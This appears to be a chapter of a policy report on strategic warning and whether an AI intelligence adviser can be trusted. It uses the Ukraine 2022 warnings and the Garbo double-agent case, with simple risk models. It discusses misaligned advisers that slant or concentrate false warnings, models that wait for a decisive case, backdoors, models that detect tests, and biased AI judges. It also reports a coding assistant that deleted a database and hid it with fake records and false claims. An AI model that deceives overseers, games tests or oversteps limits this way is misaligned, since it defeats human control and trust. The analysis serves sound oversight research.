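*Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) tests the claim, often made after disasters, that leaders ignored good warnings. It examines how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded to warnings about conflicts in Rwanda (1994), Darfur (2003), Georgia (2008) and Ukraine (2014), and treats each warning as an attempt to persuade. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer says that the results challenge accounts that mainly blame leaders for being unreceptive or lacking political will.

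One reason is that there were fewer real warnings than people remember. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), the concluding chapter by Meyer and his co-authors, argues that most reports on a foreign country's politics were not framed as warnings, hedged the warning heavily, or buried it in routine news. An analyst who tells a minister that a militia is recruiting has reported a sign of trouble, but she has not warned him unless she also says that killings are likely.

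They identify six factors that best explain why some warnings persuaded leaders and others did not:

- how hard the case was to diagnose
- how much the government had at stake politically in the country
- how capable and credible the officials giving the warning were
- whether a few highly credible outsiders, such as journalists or aid workers, were also warning
- what else was competing for leaders' attention
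- which way existing policy already leaned.

Some of these factors favour true warnings, since a credible official has usually been right before. Others have little to do with truth. A cabinet may ignore a correct warning because it arrives in a busy week, or accept a wrong one because it suits a policy already chosen. An AI adviser that learned this could hold its warning for a quiet day and word it to fit the cabinet's existing views, whether or not the warning was true.

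All four conflicts were abroad, so leaders may respond differently to a threat to their own country. However, *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019) chose to study governments and organisations that had committed themselves to preventing conflict. Even in these, existing policies, shared beliefs and organisational culture affected how persuasive warnings were.

### How much false alarms damage credibility

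The Dutch stopped listening to Colonel Oster's warnings in 1940 after too many of the dates he gave had passed without an attack. Wars are too rare for anyone to measure properly how false alarms affect trust in warnings, so most of the evidence comes from weather warnings.

In a University of Washington experiment, participants decided whether to salt roads before cold nights, and some received a computer's recommendation. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that participants trusted the warnings less and followed the advice less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. Both the effect and the increase in the false-alarm share, from 64 to 68 per cent, were moderate. According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), when a hazard has many false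 alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting people to act early, though the issuing agencies can limit scepticism by being open.

The effect is less clear outside the laboratory. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) studied tornado warnings in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, residents who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

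A prime minister is probably more like the Dutch than like these residents. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family an hour or so, while calling up the reserves is expensive and public, and she will remember who advised it.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, US intelligence had unusually good evidence that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a history published by the US Army War College, describes a mid-October briefing for President Biden that drew on intercepts, human sources and satellite images. The briefing covered the size of the Russian force, its stockpiles and a plan to seize Kyiv within days. At the end of the month, Biden shared some of this with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. All but the British prime minister found an invasion implausible.

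In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of the 30 NATO countries. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors agreed with her. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had in place. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, or expected only a limited attack. Some feared that a strong response from NATO would provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent.

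Washington's past mistakes made the warning harder to believe. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) quotes a Washington Post investigation that found Paris and Berlin remembered "emphatic U.S. claims" about Iraq. Some officials also thought Washington had badly overestimated the Afghan government, which collapsed in the summer of 2021.

It was reasonable for allies to discount the warning somewhat because of Iraq. Suppose an ally thought an invasion 10 per cent likely before hearing the warning, and believed that Washington would warn this firmly before 90 per cent of invasions and in 10 per cent of cases with no invasion. The warning should then raise its estimate to 50 per cent. If, because of Iraq, the ally thought Washington would warn this firmly in 30 per cent of cases with no invasion, the warning should raise its estimate only to 25 per cent.

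But Iraq was probably not the main reason for the doubts. Few of France's senior officials in 2022 had held power in 2003, and the two countries had since worked together closely against terrorism. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said after the invasion that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin would see it too, a mistake they could have made without any memory of Iraq.

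The Americans could have answered some of the doubts by showing their evidence, but they withheld much of it to protect their sources. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, found the warnings too vague and reasoned that if the danger were so urgent, Washington would already have sent better weapons. He also feared that a public mobilisation would wreck the economy and let Putin claim that Ukraine was the aggressor. In January the CIA director flew to Kyiv and told him of a Russian plan to seize Hostomel airport, near the capital. Ukraine's military intelligence largely agreed with the Americans, but Zelensky still held back from full mobilisation. LRT's *Only Brits and Balts were onboard* (2022), which summarises the Post's investigation, says officials in Kyiv asked for proof and reportedly got none until the last four or five days before the invasion.

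The US government also took the unusual step of making its case in public:

| Date | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Satellite photographs and a Russian plan to attack on several fronts, with up to 175,000 troops |
| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives were in place to stage a fake attack on their own side |
| 20 January | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials to run an occupied Ukraine |
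| 28 January | Russia was building field hospitals and stockpiling blood |
| 3 February | Russia planned to film a fake massacre, with actors as mourners |
| 11 February | The invasion could come "any day now", and Americans should leave |

Britain backed the American account with its own analysis. Anyone could check part of the case, because private companies were selling satellite images of the same troops. But the allies disputed what Putin intended, which the images could not show.

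The predicted dates also caused trouble. Officials expected an attack around 16 February, and when that day passed quietly, they gave vaguer ranges and then stopped naming dates. Jones notes that this raised concerns about "crying wolf". The invasion began early on 24 February, after the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service had arrived in Kyiv for talks the evening before.

The warnings did not deter Russia, but Jones argues that they gave NATO time to prepare and helped Ukraine get weapons. His account draws heavily on interviews in which US officials looked back on their own success, so it may flatter them. He also records their large mistake of expecting Kyiv to fall within days. An ally that believed everything the Americans told it would have foreseen the invasion, but it would also have expected Kyiv to fall and might have seen little point in arming Ukraine.

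### When persuasion does more good than harm

A simple model shows when the small state should want a more persuasive adviser. In the model, a serious threat is developing in 2 per cent of months, and the adviser warns of 90 per cent of these threats. If the adviser is unpersuasive, the prime minister acts on half of its true warnings and a tenth of its false ones, because her other sources help her tell them apart. If the adviser is very persuasive, she acts on 80 per cent of the true warnings and 40 per cent of the false ones. The harm from acting on a false alarm is 1, and the harm from a miss is 20.

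Persuasion helps by preventing misses. The average gain per month is

0.02 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 20 = 0.108.

It does harm by making her act on more false alarms. If the adviser raises a false warning in a share f of quiet months, the average cost per month is

0.98 × f × (0.4 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.294 × f.

| | False warnings in 5% of quiet months | False warnings in 50% of quiet months |
|---|---|---|
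| Gain from persuasion | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Cost of persuasion | 0.015 | 0.147 |
| Net effect | 0.093 better | 0.039 worse |
| Chance that a given warning is true | 27% | 3.5% |

The gain and the cost are equal when f is about 37 per cent. At that rate, a warning has a 4.8 per cent chance of being true, which is just high enough to justify acting on it if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Persuasion is therefore useful only if the adviser's warnings are likely enough to be true to justify action, and otherwise it does harm.

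The result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were 50 times as bad, persuasion would be worth having even from an adviser that raised false warnings in half of all quiet months. If mobilising might start a war, a false alarm would be much worse, and persuasion would become harmful at a lower rate of false warnings. The result also depends on whether the adviser withholds true warnings. If it withheld so many that it warned of fewer than about 12 per cent of real threats, its persuasiveness would do more harm than good even if it raised false warnings in only 5 per cent of quiet months.

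A prime minister might not notice that an adviser raises a false alarm every other month. A predicted date passing without an attack proves little, as February 2022 showed, and a persuasive adviser can always say that the enemy has postponed the attack. A misaligned adviser could also concentrate its false warnings. If it covered ten countries and raised false alarms in half of all quiet months for one of them and never for the rest, its average rate would be 5 per cent. In the table it would look like the good adviser, even though it raised false alarms about that one country as often as the bad adviser.

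Whether persuasive skill is safe therefore depends on what the adviser uses it for. Tests may expose honest mistakes, but the adviser must be aligned for the service to be confident that it won't argue just as well for a warning it has reason to think is false.

### Ways to make persuasion safer

The simplest rule would let the adviser present evidence and a probability but forbid it to argue. A neutral style need not make a warning weak, since the road-salting researchers concluded that warnings work best when they include a probability. But the adviser would still have the power to persuade, because AI models in experiments are most persuasive when they use facts and evidence, and the adviser could still choose which facts to show. A service that enforced the rule strictly might also get the cautious reports that Meyer and his co-authors found, in which readers could hardly recognise a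 warning.

Another approach is to agree in advance what evidence will trigger which action, so that nobody has to persuade anyone during the crisis. NATO did something similar in November 2021. After a month of briefings, the doubters and the believers agreed to disagree about whether Russia would invade, but to start planning in case it did. LRT quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, describing a bargain in which Washington would take diplomacy seriously if the doubters took planning for troops and sanctions seriously. A French official could support the planning without believing the warning, as long as he accepted that he might be wrong.

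The small state could make such an agreement in a quiet year, setting lower thresholds for smaller actions. Suppose dispersing aircraft and recalling key officers causes a loss of 0.3 units if there is no attack, and prevents half the harm of a miss if there is one. That step is worthwhile once the chance of attack passes 0.3 / (0.3 + 10), or about 2.9 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for a full call-up. A warning from the adviser that raises false alarms in half of all quiet months has a 3.5 per cent chance of being true, which would justify the smaller step but not the call-up.

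However, such an agreement gives more power to whoever measures the evidence. If the cabinet has promised to call up the reserves at 5 per cent, an adviser that wants a call-up can report 5 instead of 4 without having to persuade anyone. The cabinet could instead tie its thresholds to things that people can count for themselves, such as brigades near the border. But as with the simple alarms, an enemy that knew the thresholds could stay below them, or cross them every few months until the state could no longer afford to respond. If the neighbour had similar rules, each side's precautions could trigger the other's.

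Leaders may also break the agreement when the time comes. NATO's bargain is a weak precedent because the allies made it during the crisis and committed themselves only to planning, which is a small burden. Zelensky faced the much larger burden of mobilising and made no such bargain.

The service could also keep the adviser away from the prime minister and have a human analyst make the case. The prime minister can question an analyst, who has a career to lose. *Warning about war* also includes the credibility of the person warning among its six factors. But an analyst whom the adviser has convinced will sincerely repeat its errors. The CIA specialist who defended Curveball likewise seems to have believed him. The prime minister may also trust the adviser's errors more when they come from a person.

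In the model, a human analyst who passes on the adviser's warnings helps only if she also filters them. Suppose that the adviser raises false warnings in half of all quiet months, and that the analyst is as persuasive as the adviser. If she rejects half of the false warnings and a tenth of the true ones, the gain from persuasion is 0.097 and the loss is 0.074, so persuasion becomes worthwhile. If she rejects only a fifth of the false warnings and none of the true ones, the loss of 0.118 still exceeds the gain of 0.108. An analyst who is less persuasive than the adviser would also lose some of the benefit of true warnings, and AI models already out-argue champion debaters.

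The most ambitious proposal is to train the adviser to make arguments that convince people only when the conclusions are true. Developers could reward it when readers accept a correct conclusion and penalise it when they accept a wrong one. The training would not have to succeed completely. If persuasion raised the prime minister's acceptance of false warnings from 0.1 to 0.3 instead of 0.4, the harm from persuasion would fall to 0.098, and even the adviser that gives false warnings in half of all quiet months would do more good than harm by being persuasive.

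Current models do not obviously have this property. In Liu and colleagues' paid quiz, Claude outperformed human persuaders by more when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, though people arguing for right answers did so well that Claude had little room to do better.

Training of this kind also needs cases where the developers know the truth. Quiz questions and old wars provide some, but an adviser could learn to argue honestly about those and behave differently when nobody can know the answer yet. When the truth is unknown, developers would have to rely on people to judge whether an argument was sound, and the adviser might learn to convince the judges even when its argument was unsound. A second AI could help the judges by attacking the argument, but they would still have to decide which system to believe. If the training did work, the adviser would be unable or unwilling to win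 an argument for a false warning, so the state would have made persuasion safe by making the adviser better aligned.

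## Why a good record cannot establish trust in warnings of rare events

The small state's prime minister cannot see how well aligned her adviser is, so she will probably judge it by its record, as she would a new ambassador. Suppose that over five years it has been right about troop movements, elections and fuel prices, and nobody has caught it slanting a brief. That record is good evidence about its work on those subjects, but much weaker evidence that it will warn her of an invasion.

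### How many attacks it would take

Suppose the adviser misses a share f of attacks, and each attack is an independent trial. The chance that it catches n attacks in a row is (1 − f)^n. Statisticians commonly ask how high f could be before such a run had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The answer comes from solving

(1 − f)^n = 0.05,

which gives f ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with this much confidence that the adviser misses fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, the state would have to watch it catch about 300 without a miss. At one attack a decade, that would take 3,000 years.

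| Attacks caught, with no misses | Years needed, at one attack a decade | Highest miss rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 50 | 45% |
| 10 | 100 | 26% |
| 30 | 300 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 1% |

Quiet years show how often the adviser raises false alarms, but not whether it would detect a real threat. Even an adviser that had lost its link to the satellites would miss nothing in a decade without threats to detect.

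The prime minister may not need a miss rate as low as 1 per cent. If her human analysts would miss half of all attacks, correct warnings of five attacks in a row would be enough to show that the adviser is better than they are, but that would still take fifty years. If thirty allied states used the same model, and their neighbours were similar enough for the cases to be comparable, they could pool their experience of 300 attacks in a century, but they would have replaced the model many times by then.

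Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

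According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Someone who believes after such a test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have more or less believed it beforehand. Very high confidence therefore has to come mostly from something other than the record, such as knowledge of how the developers built the system.

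Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Replacing one AI model with another is a much bigger change than a repair. A service that installs a new model every year can learn something about it from the old model's record, but has no good way to measure how similar the two are.

Testing can be quick when a system rarely receives inputs in real use, but strategic warning lacks representative test cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month in real use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the same standard in about 16 days. An adviser that faces a real invasion once a decade but can assess a simulated one in ten minutes could work through 300 of them in about two days. However, Littlewood and Strigini point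 out that test results predict a program's reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and nobody knows what a representative sample of future surprise attacks would contain.

### What AI forecasters have been tested on

AI systems do have long records on other questions about the future, and by late 2026 those records were very good. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

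ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that models had not equalled them in its own work, though it acknowledged that its sample was small. Metaculus's summer results, in which professionals and AI systems answered the same questions in the same months, support the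 institute's finding.

In an April 2025 plan, Balakrishnan and colleagues judged that no AI could reliably forecast geopolitical flashpoints. That judgement now looks out of date for ordinary political questions, but surprise attacks are different, partly because forecasting contests include so few of them. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 contest, all to be settled between January and May. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The topics included geopolitics and nuclear risks, and ForecastBench draws some questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. These questions test knowledge of war, but a forecaster can often do well on them by assuming that next month will resemble the last.

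A score averaged over hundreds of questions would hardly reveal a blind spot for invasions. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two advisers answer 1,000 questions and do equally well on 999 of them, with an average score of about 0.1. On the last question, about an invasion that does happen, one gives a probability of 60 per cent and the other 1 per cent. The second adviser's average is worse by

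(0.99² − 0.40²) / 1,000 = 0.0008,

or less than 1 per cent of its score. The prime minister would regard the two as equally good, although only one had warned her.

Contests can also encourage forecasters to expect little change, which is dangerous in a warning service. Metaculus told its own AI forecasters that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for most questions, but if invasions come once a decade, an adviser that gives a probability of 1 in 120 every month will be right on average without ever warning anyone.

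An attacker also looks for whatever its victim does not expect, whereas Tesla does not choose its delivery figures to surprise forecasters. Suppose the adviser would catch 19 of 20 kinds of attack and miss the twentieth, an attack through the power grid. If neighbours chose their methods at random, the adviser would miss 5 per cent of attacks. But a neighbour that knew about the gap would use it every time. If the adviser runs on a commercial model, the neighbour may be able to buy access to the same model and rehearse against it.

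Some of the skill surely carries over, since an adviser that weighs evidence well about elections has an advantage in judging what armies will do. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander leaves open how much carries over and describes two areas where the skill seems to weaken. The first is conditional questions, such as whether the neighbour will attack if the small state calls up its reserves, which are often what a prime minister most needs answered. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander they thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters.

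The other is progress in AI itself, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. Alexander lists among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Progress in AI is hard to forecast from the past because it keeps departing from past patterns, and the same is true of surprise attacks.

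### An adviser that waits

Even a long record on exactly the right questions would not expose an adviser that behaves well until a case it cares about comes up. Suppose the prime minister thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her adviser is misaligned, and her officials then check 100 of its assessments and find nothing wrong. How much less suspicious she should become depends on the kind of misalignment she suspects. The table assumes that an honest adviser would always pass and that officials catch half of all slanted assessments.

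| How the misaligned adviser behaves | Chance that it passes all 100 checks | Her suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slants one assessment in 10 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Slants one assessment in 100 | 61% | 3.1% |
| Slants nothing until the decisive crisis | 100% | 5% |

In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 1, because the record is equally probable whether the adviser is honest or waiting. Ten thousand more good assessments would leave her suspicion at 5 per cent.

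MI5, the British security service, exploited this in the Second World War. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the Spaniard Juan Pujol offered to spy on Britain for Germany in 1941 while hoping to work for the British. By 1944 he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents, and the Germans believed they were all real.

MI5 built up that belief partly by giving the Germans true information. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the imaginary agents accurately reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that "your last reports were magnificent".

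MI5 planned to do the same on D-Day. Pujol, whom MI5 called Garbo, told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at three in the morning on 6 June 1944, when he would report that troops were about to leave for France. According to Thames & Hudson's account of the case, the British had timed this notice so that it would make no military difference. The German operator was not on the air at the agreed time. When the Germans realised what they had missed, they trusted Garbo more, and he complained to them about their negligence.

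He used that trust three days later, on 9 June, when he reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would fall on the Pas de Calais. The army supposedly waiting to cross the Channel for that attack did not exist. MI5 credits the deception with keeping two armoured divisions and 19 infantry divisions near Calais through July and August. On 29 July, the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

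This is MI5's account of its own success, and Garbo had help. Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely target, and other agents under British control supported the story. According to HistoryNet, the Germans relied on their spies in Britain for strategic warning, and all of those spies worked for the British. It is hard to say how many divisions Garbo alone kept at Calais. But his earlier reports gave the Germans no protection against the false one, because MI5 had written them to earn the Germans' trust.

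A true report lowers suspicion only if a deceiver would have been less likely to send it. The Germans counted how often the double agent Garbo was right, but MI5 was happy to send them true reports that arrived too late. The Germans would have learned more by counting only the true reports that arrived in time to hurt the Allies. An intelligence service could score its AI adviser in a similar way. If it suspects that the adviser has learned to agree with the office, it should give little credit for the hundreds of times the adviser agreed and the office was right, and a lot for the times the adviser contradicted the office and proved correct.

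A good record can also keep a source in use after people have begun to suspect it. From 1985, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed the agency's agents to Moscow. Time's *The CIA* reports that this helped Moscow plant at least half a dozen double agents, who gave the CIA a mixture of real and false secrets. CIA officials discovered this in 1991. In 1995, the agency admitted to Congress that it had kept sending the White House and the Pentagon reports from sources it knew or suspected Moscow controlled, without warning its readers.

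One officer sent out 16 such reports. He defended this by saying that the material was still valuable and accurate, and much of it probably was, since double agents need true information to win trust. But the CIA could never be sure that it had separated the true parts from the false.

By 1993 the CIA had begun to add warnings to these reports, but the warnings did not always reach the people who needed them. Time describes one that was attached to a report on Russian air defences. Air Force officials thought the report would help to justify their $73 billion F-22 fighter programme, and they cut the warning from the summary they sent to John Deutch, then a senior Pentagon official and later the CIA director who had to explain the affair. The cost of the false reports is less certain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies* reports that the agency blamed them for billions of dollars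 of unnecessary spending on weapons, while The Independent wrote only that they may have led to new arms programmes.

Garbo and the double agents worked for governments that had a plan. An AI adviser may have none, and Anthropic's main reassurance about its models in government was that it had found no coherent goals of this kind. The 5 per cent in the example is only an assumption. But an adviser can produce the same record without a plan. A backdoor would leave the record clean until its trigger appeared, and an adviser that had learned to agree with its readers would do well until they were confidently wrong, as Israeli military intelligence was in October 1973.

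### Tests that a model recognises

Officials could simulate the decisive case and see what the adviser does. This works only if the adviser cannot tell the test from a real crisis, and models are getting better at detecting tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often recognize tests, and that inconsistent data can reveal a test.

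If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the service learns very little from most tests. Suppose a misaligned adviser would misbehave in 20 per cent of the crises it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it took all 100 test crises to be real, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once. If it recognised 95 of them as tests, it might misbehave only in the other five, and would have a 33 per cent chance of passing (0.8^5). A clean result would then lower the estimated probability that the adviser is misaligned only from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

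That is close to the worst case. A model can suspect a test without changing what it does. It might also suspect a test during a real crisis, and if suspicion is what keeps it honest, it would be honest then too. But a real crisis has signs that testers can hardly fake, such as months of consistent files and thousands of news reports. And some models do change their behavior in response to the idea of a test, as those in Chupilkin's experiment did.

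Testers can make test cases harder for a model to recognise by hiding them in ordinary work, for example by planting a signal in a real file. They can also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which may show that it suspects a test, but this method may be getting less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

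### What other evidence can add

A good record is still worth having, because it rules out the most common faults. Suppose the prime minister's 5 per cent suspicion consists of a 4 per cent chance that the adviser slants one assessment in ten and a 1 per cent chance that it is waiting to deceive her. After 100 clean checks, her total suspicion should fall to about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that the adviser is waiting. A record also exposes incompetence, because an adviser that cannot tell a field hospital from a market will make that mistake on quiet days too. Incompetence is probably a more common reason for bad advice than deliberate waiting.

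Near misses add cases to the record. The small state may see only one invasion a decade but two scares a year, in which the neighbour moves troops and then withdraws them. If the adviser promptly reports the preparations in all 20 scares over ten years, the formula puts its rate of missing such preparations below about 14 per cent, a far tighter limit than one invasion could give. The scares are weaker evidence of how well the adviser judges intent, because nobody may learn whether the neighbour had meant to attack. An adviser waiting to mislead the state in a real invasion would also report the scares correctly.

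Historical replays come closest to the fast testing that Butler and Finelli had in mind. Suppose historians assembled 60 files on past crises that ended in attack, each containing only what analysts knew at the time. An adviser that warned of all 60 attacks would have a miss rate below about 5 per cent, provided that future attacks resembled past ones. The service would also need files on a similar number of crises that ended peacefully, because otherwise an adviser could pass by always predicting war.

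The adviser's training data includes the history on which it is tested. A modern model given the Israeli intelligence file for early October 1973 may well have learned in training that Egypt attacked on the 6th, so a correct warning would show only that it had recalled the attack. If it recognises 50 of the 60 cases, only ten remain as a test of its warnings, and the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score rises from 5 per cent to 26 per cent.

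Testers can change the names, dates and places in the file on the 1973 Yom Kippur War, but a canal crossing on a religious holiday is still easy to recognise. If they change enough to disguise it, they are no longer testing the adviser on what happened. It might be better to pair the disguised file for October 1973 with one for that May, when a similar Egyptian build-up proved to be a drill. An adviser that remembers only the October war would probably warn of war in both cases. A developer could also train a model only on text from before 1973, but that would be a different and probably much weaker model than the one advising the prime minister.

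A service can test a model on crises that never became public, such as plots it stopped and alarms it quietly called off, because a model trained outside the service should not have read the files. But those files contain few successful surprise attacks, because such attacks usually become famous. The service can also test the model on events since its training ended, but these may include only one or two wars before the service installs the next model.

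Inspecting a model's internals offers a way to distinguish an honest adviser from one waiting to deceive before the decisive case, which the Germans never had with Garbo. Suppose that a detector trained on a model's internal activity flags 70 per cent of deceptive models and 10 per cent of honest ones. One result from this detector is stronger evidence of whether the adviser is waiting to deceive than any number of accurate briefs. If the detector does not flag the adviser, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, and the probability that the adviser is deceptive falls from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If the detector does flag it, the probability rises from 5 per cent to 27 per cent.

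But the 70 per cent figure would have to come from tests on models known to be deceptive. Developers can make some by training models to deceive, though a detector that works on those may fail on a model that became deceptive in another way. The service also needs access to the model's internals, which a company selling the model may refuse. And an adviser that has merely learned to agree with the office may have nothing resembling an intention to deceive, so the detector could miss it.

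## AI systems that assess threats from other AI systems

A warning service in 2026 has to watch AI systems as well as armies, and it will be tempted to give much of that work to its AI adviser. Suppose the small state's prime minister wants to know whether her neighbour's AI programme could soon produce dangerous cyberweapons, whether any AI agents in her own ministries are misbehaving, and whether the new version of the adviser that its developer wants to install next month is safe.

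Judging the neighbour's AI programme most resembles ordinary intelligence work. Satellite images show data centres, customs records reveal some chip purchases, and engineers change jobs and talk. If the neighbour publishes a model, the decision-maker's own experts can download and test it. This evidence may contradict the AI adviser if it is wrong.

She has much less evidence about the agents in her ministries, because their misbehaviour appears mainly in logs that hardly anyone reads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026. Reading them all at a minute each would have taken more than 100,000 people the whole month.

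The decision-maker knows least about the new version of her AI adviser. It has no track record, and the only people who have studied it closely work for the company that wants to sell it. The current adviser may be her best source of expertise on the new version, but the same company built both, probably from similar data, and the new version may be little more than a retrained copy.

### A list of indicators for loss of control

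The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has applied the classic method of strategic warning to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They take their method from the Cold War lists of indicators, and call a documented case of an indicator, in a laboratory or in real use, an indication. They propose seven indicators:

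- scheming, which means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deceiving people, by false statements or by omission
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources or permissions without authority
- competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not what the developers wanted
- drifting away from alignment during use.

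They also propose six levels of severity:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
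| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, remedies do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The think tank's two crisis exercises suggested that policymakers know little about loss of control, so a shared scale could be useful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that the worst case should be a national priority even if its probability is only 5 per cent. The threshold formula for warnings supports acting at 5 per cent if a miss is at least 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is a modest assumption for a catastrophe.

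Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and one of their cases shows how hard it would be to assign one. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They link this behaviour to three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident therefore meets most of the conditions for level 4, although it was quickly contained and not widespread. The scale does not make clear whether a level requires all its conditions.

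Scheming and deception usually appear together in AI systems, so they should not count as separate evidence of a threat. The assessed threat level can also rise simply because researchers look harder.

A more basic difficulty is that scheming is covert by definition, whereas an army can hardly hide its divisions. If observers see no scheming, there may be none, or it may be successfully hidden. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge two related limits: loss of control may come by a route nobody foresaw, and by level 4 the systems involved may already be in wide use and acting faster than people can respond.

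People cannot check millions of transcripts for these seven behaviours on their own. Other AI systems will do most of this work, so the scale can be only as reliable as their judgement.

### Judges that favour answers like their own

Researchers use the term "judge" for a model that grades the work of models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own output over text by people or other models. The term describes only behaviour and does not imply that models have any notion of themselves.

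*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But models also favoured their own answers when they had answered badly. Stronger models made fewer errors, but favoured their own answers more strongly when they were wrong. If the prime minister's AI adviser wrongly treats some behaviour as harmless, it will probably overlook that behaviour in a successor that makes the same mistake.

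Using a different model as the judge solves only part of the problem, because judges also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures resemblance by how far two models agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. The paper refines this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer.

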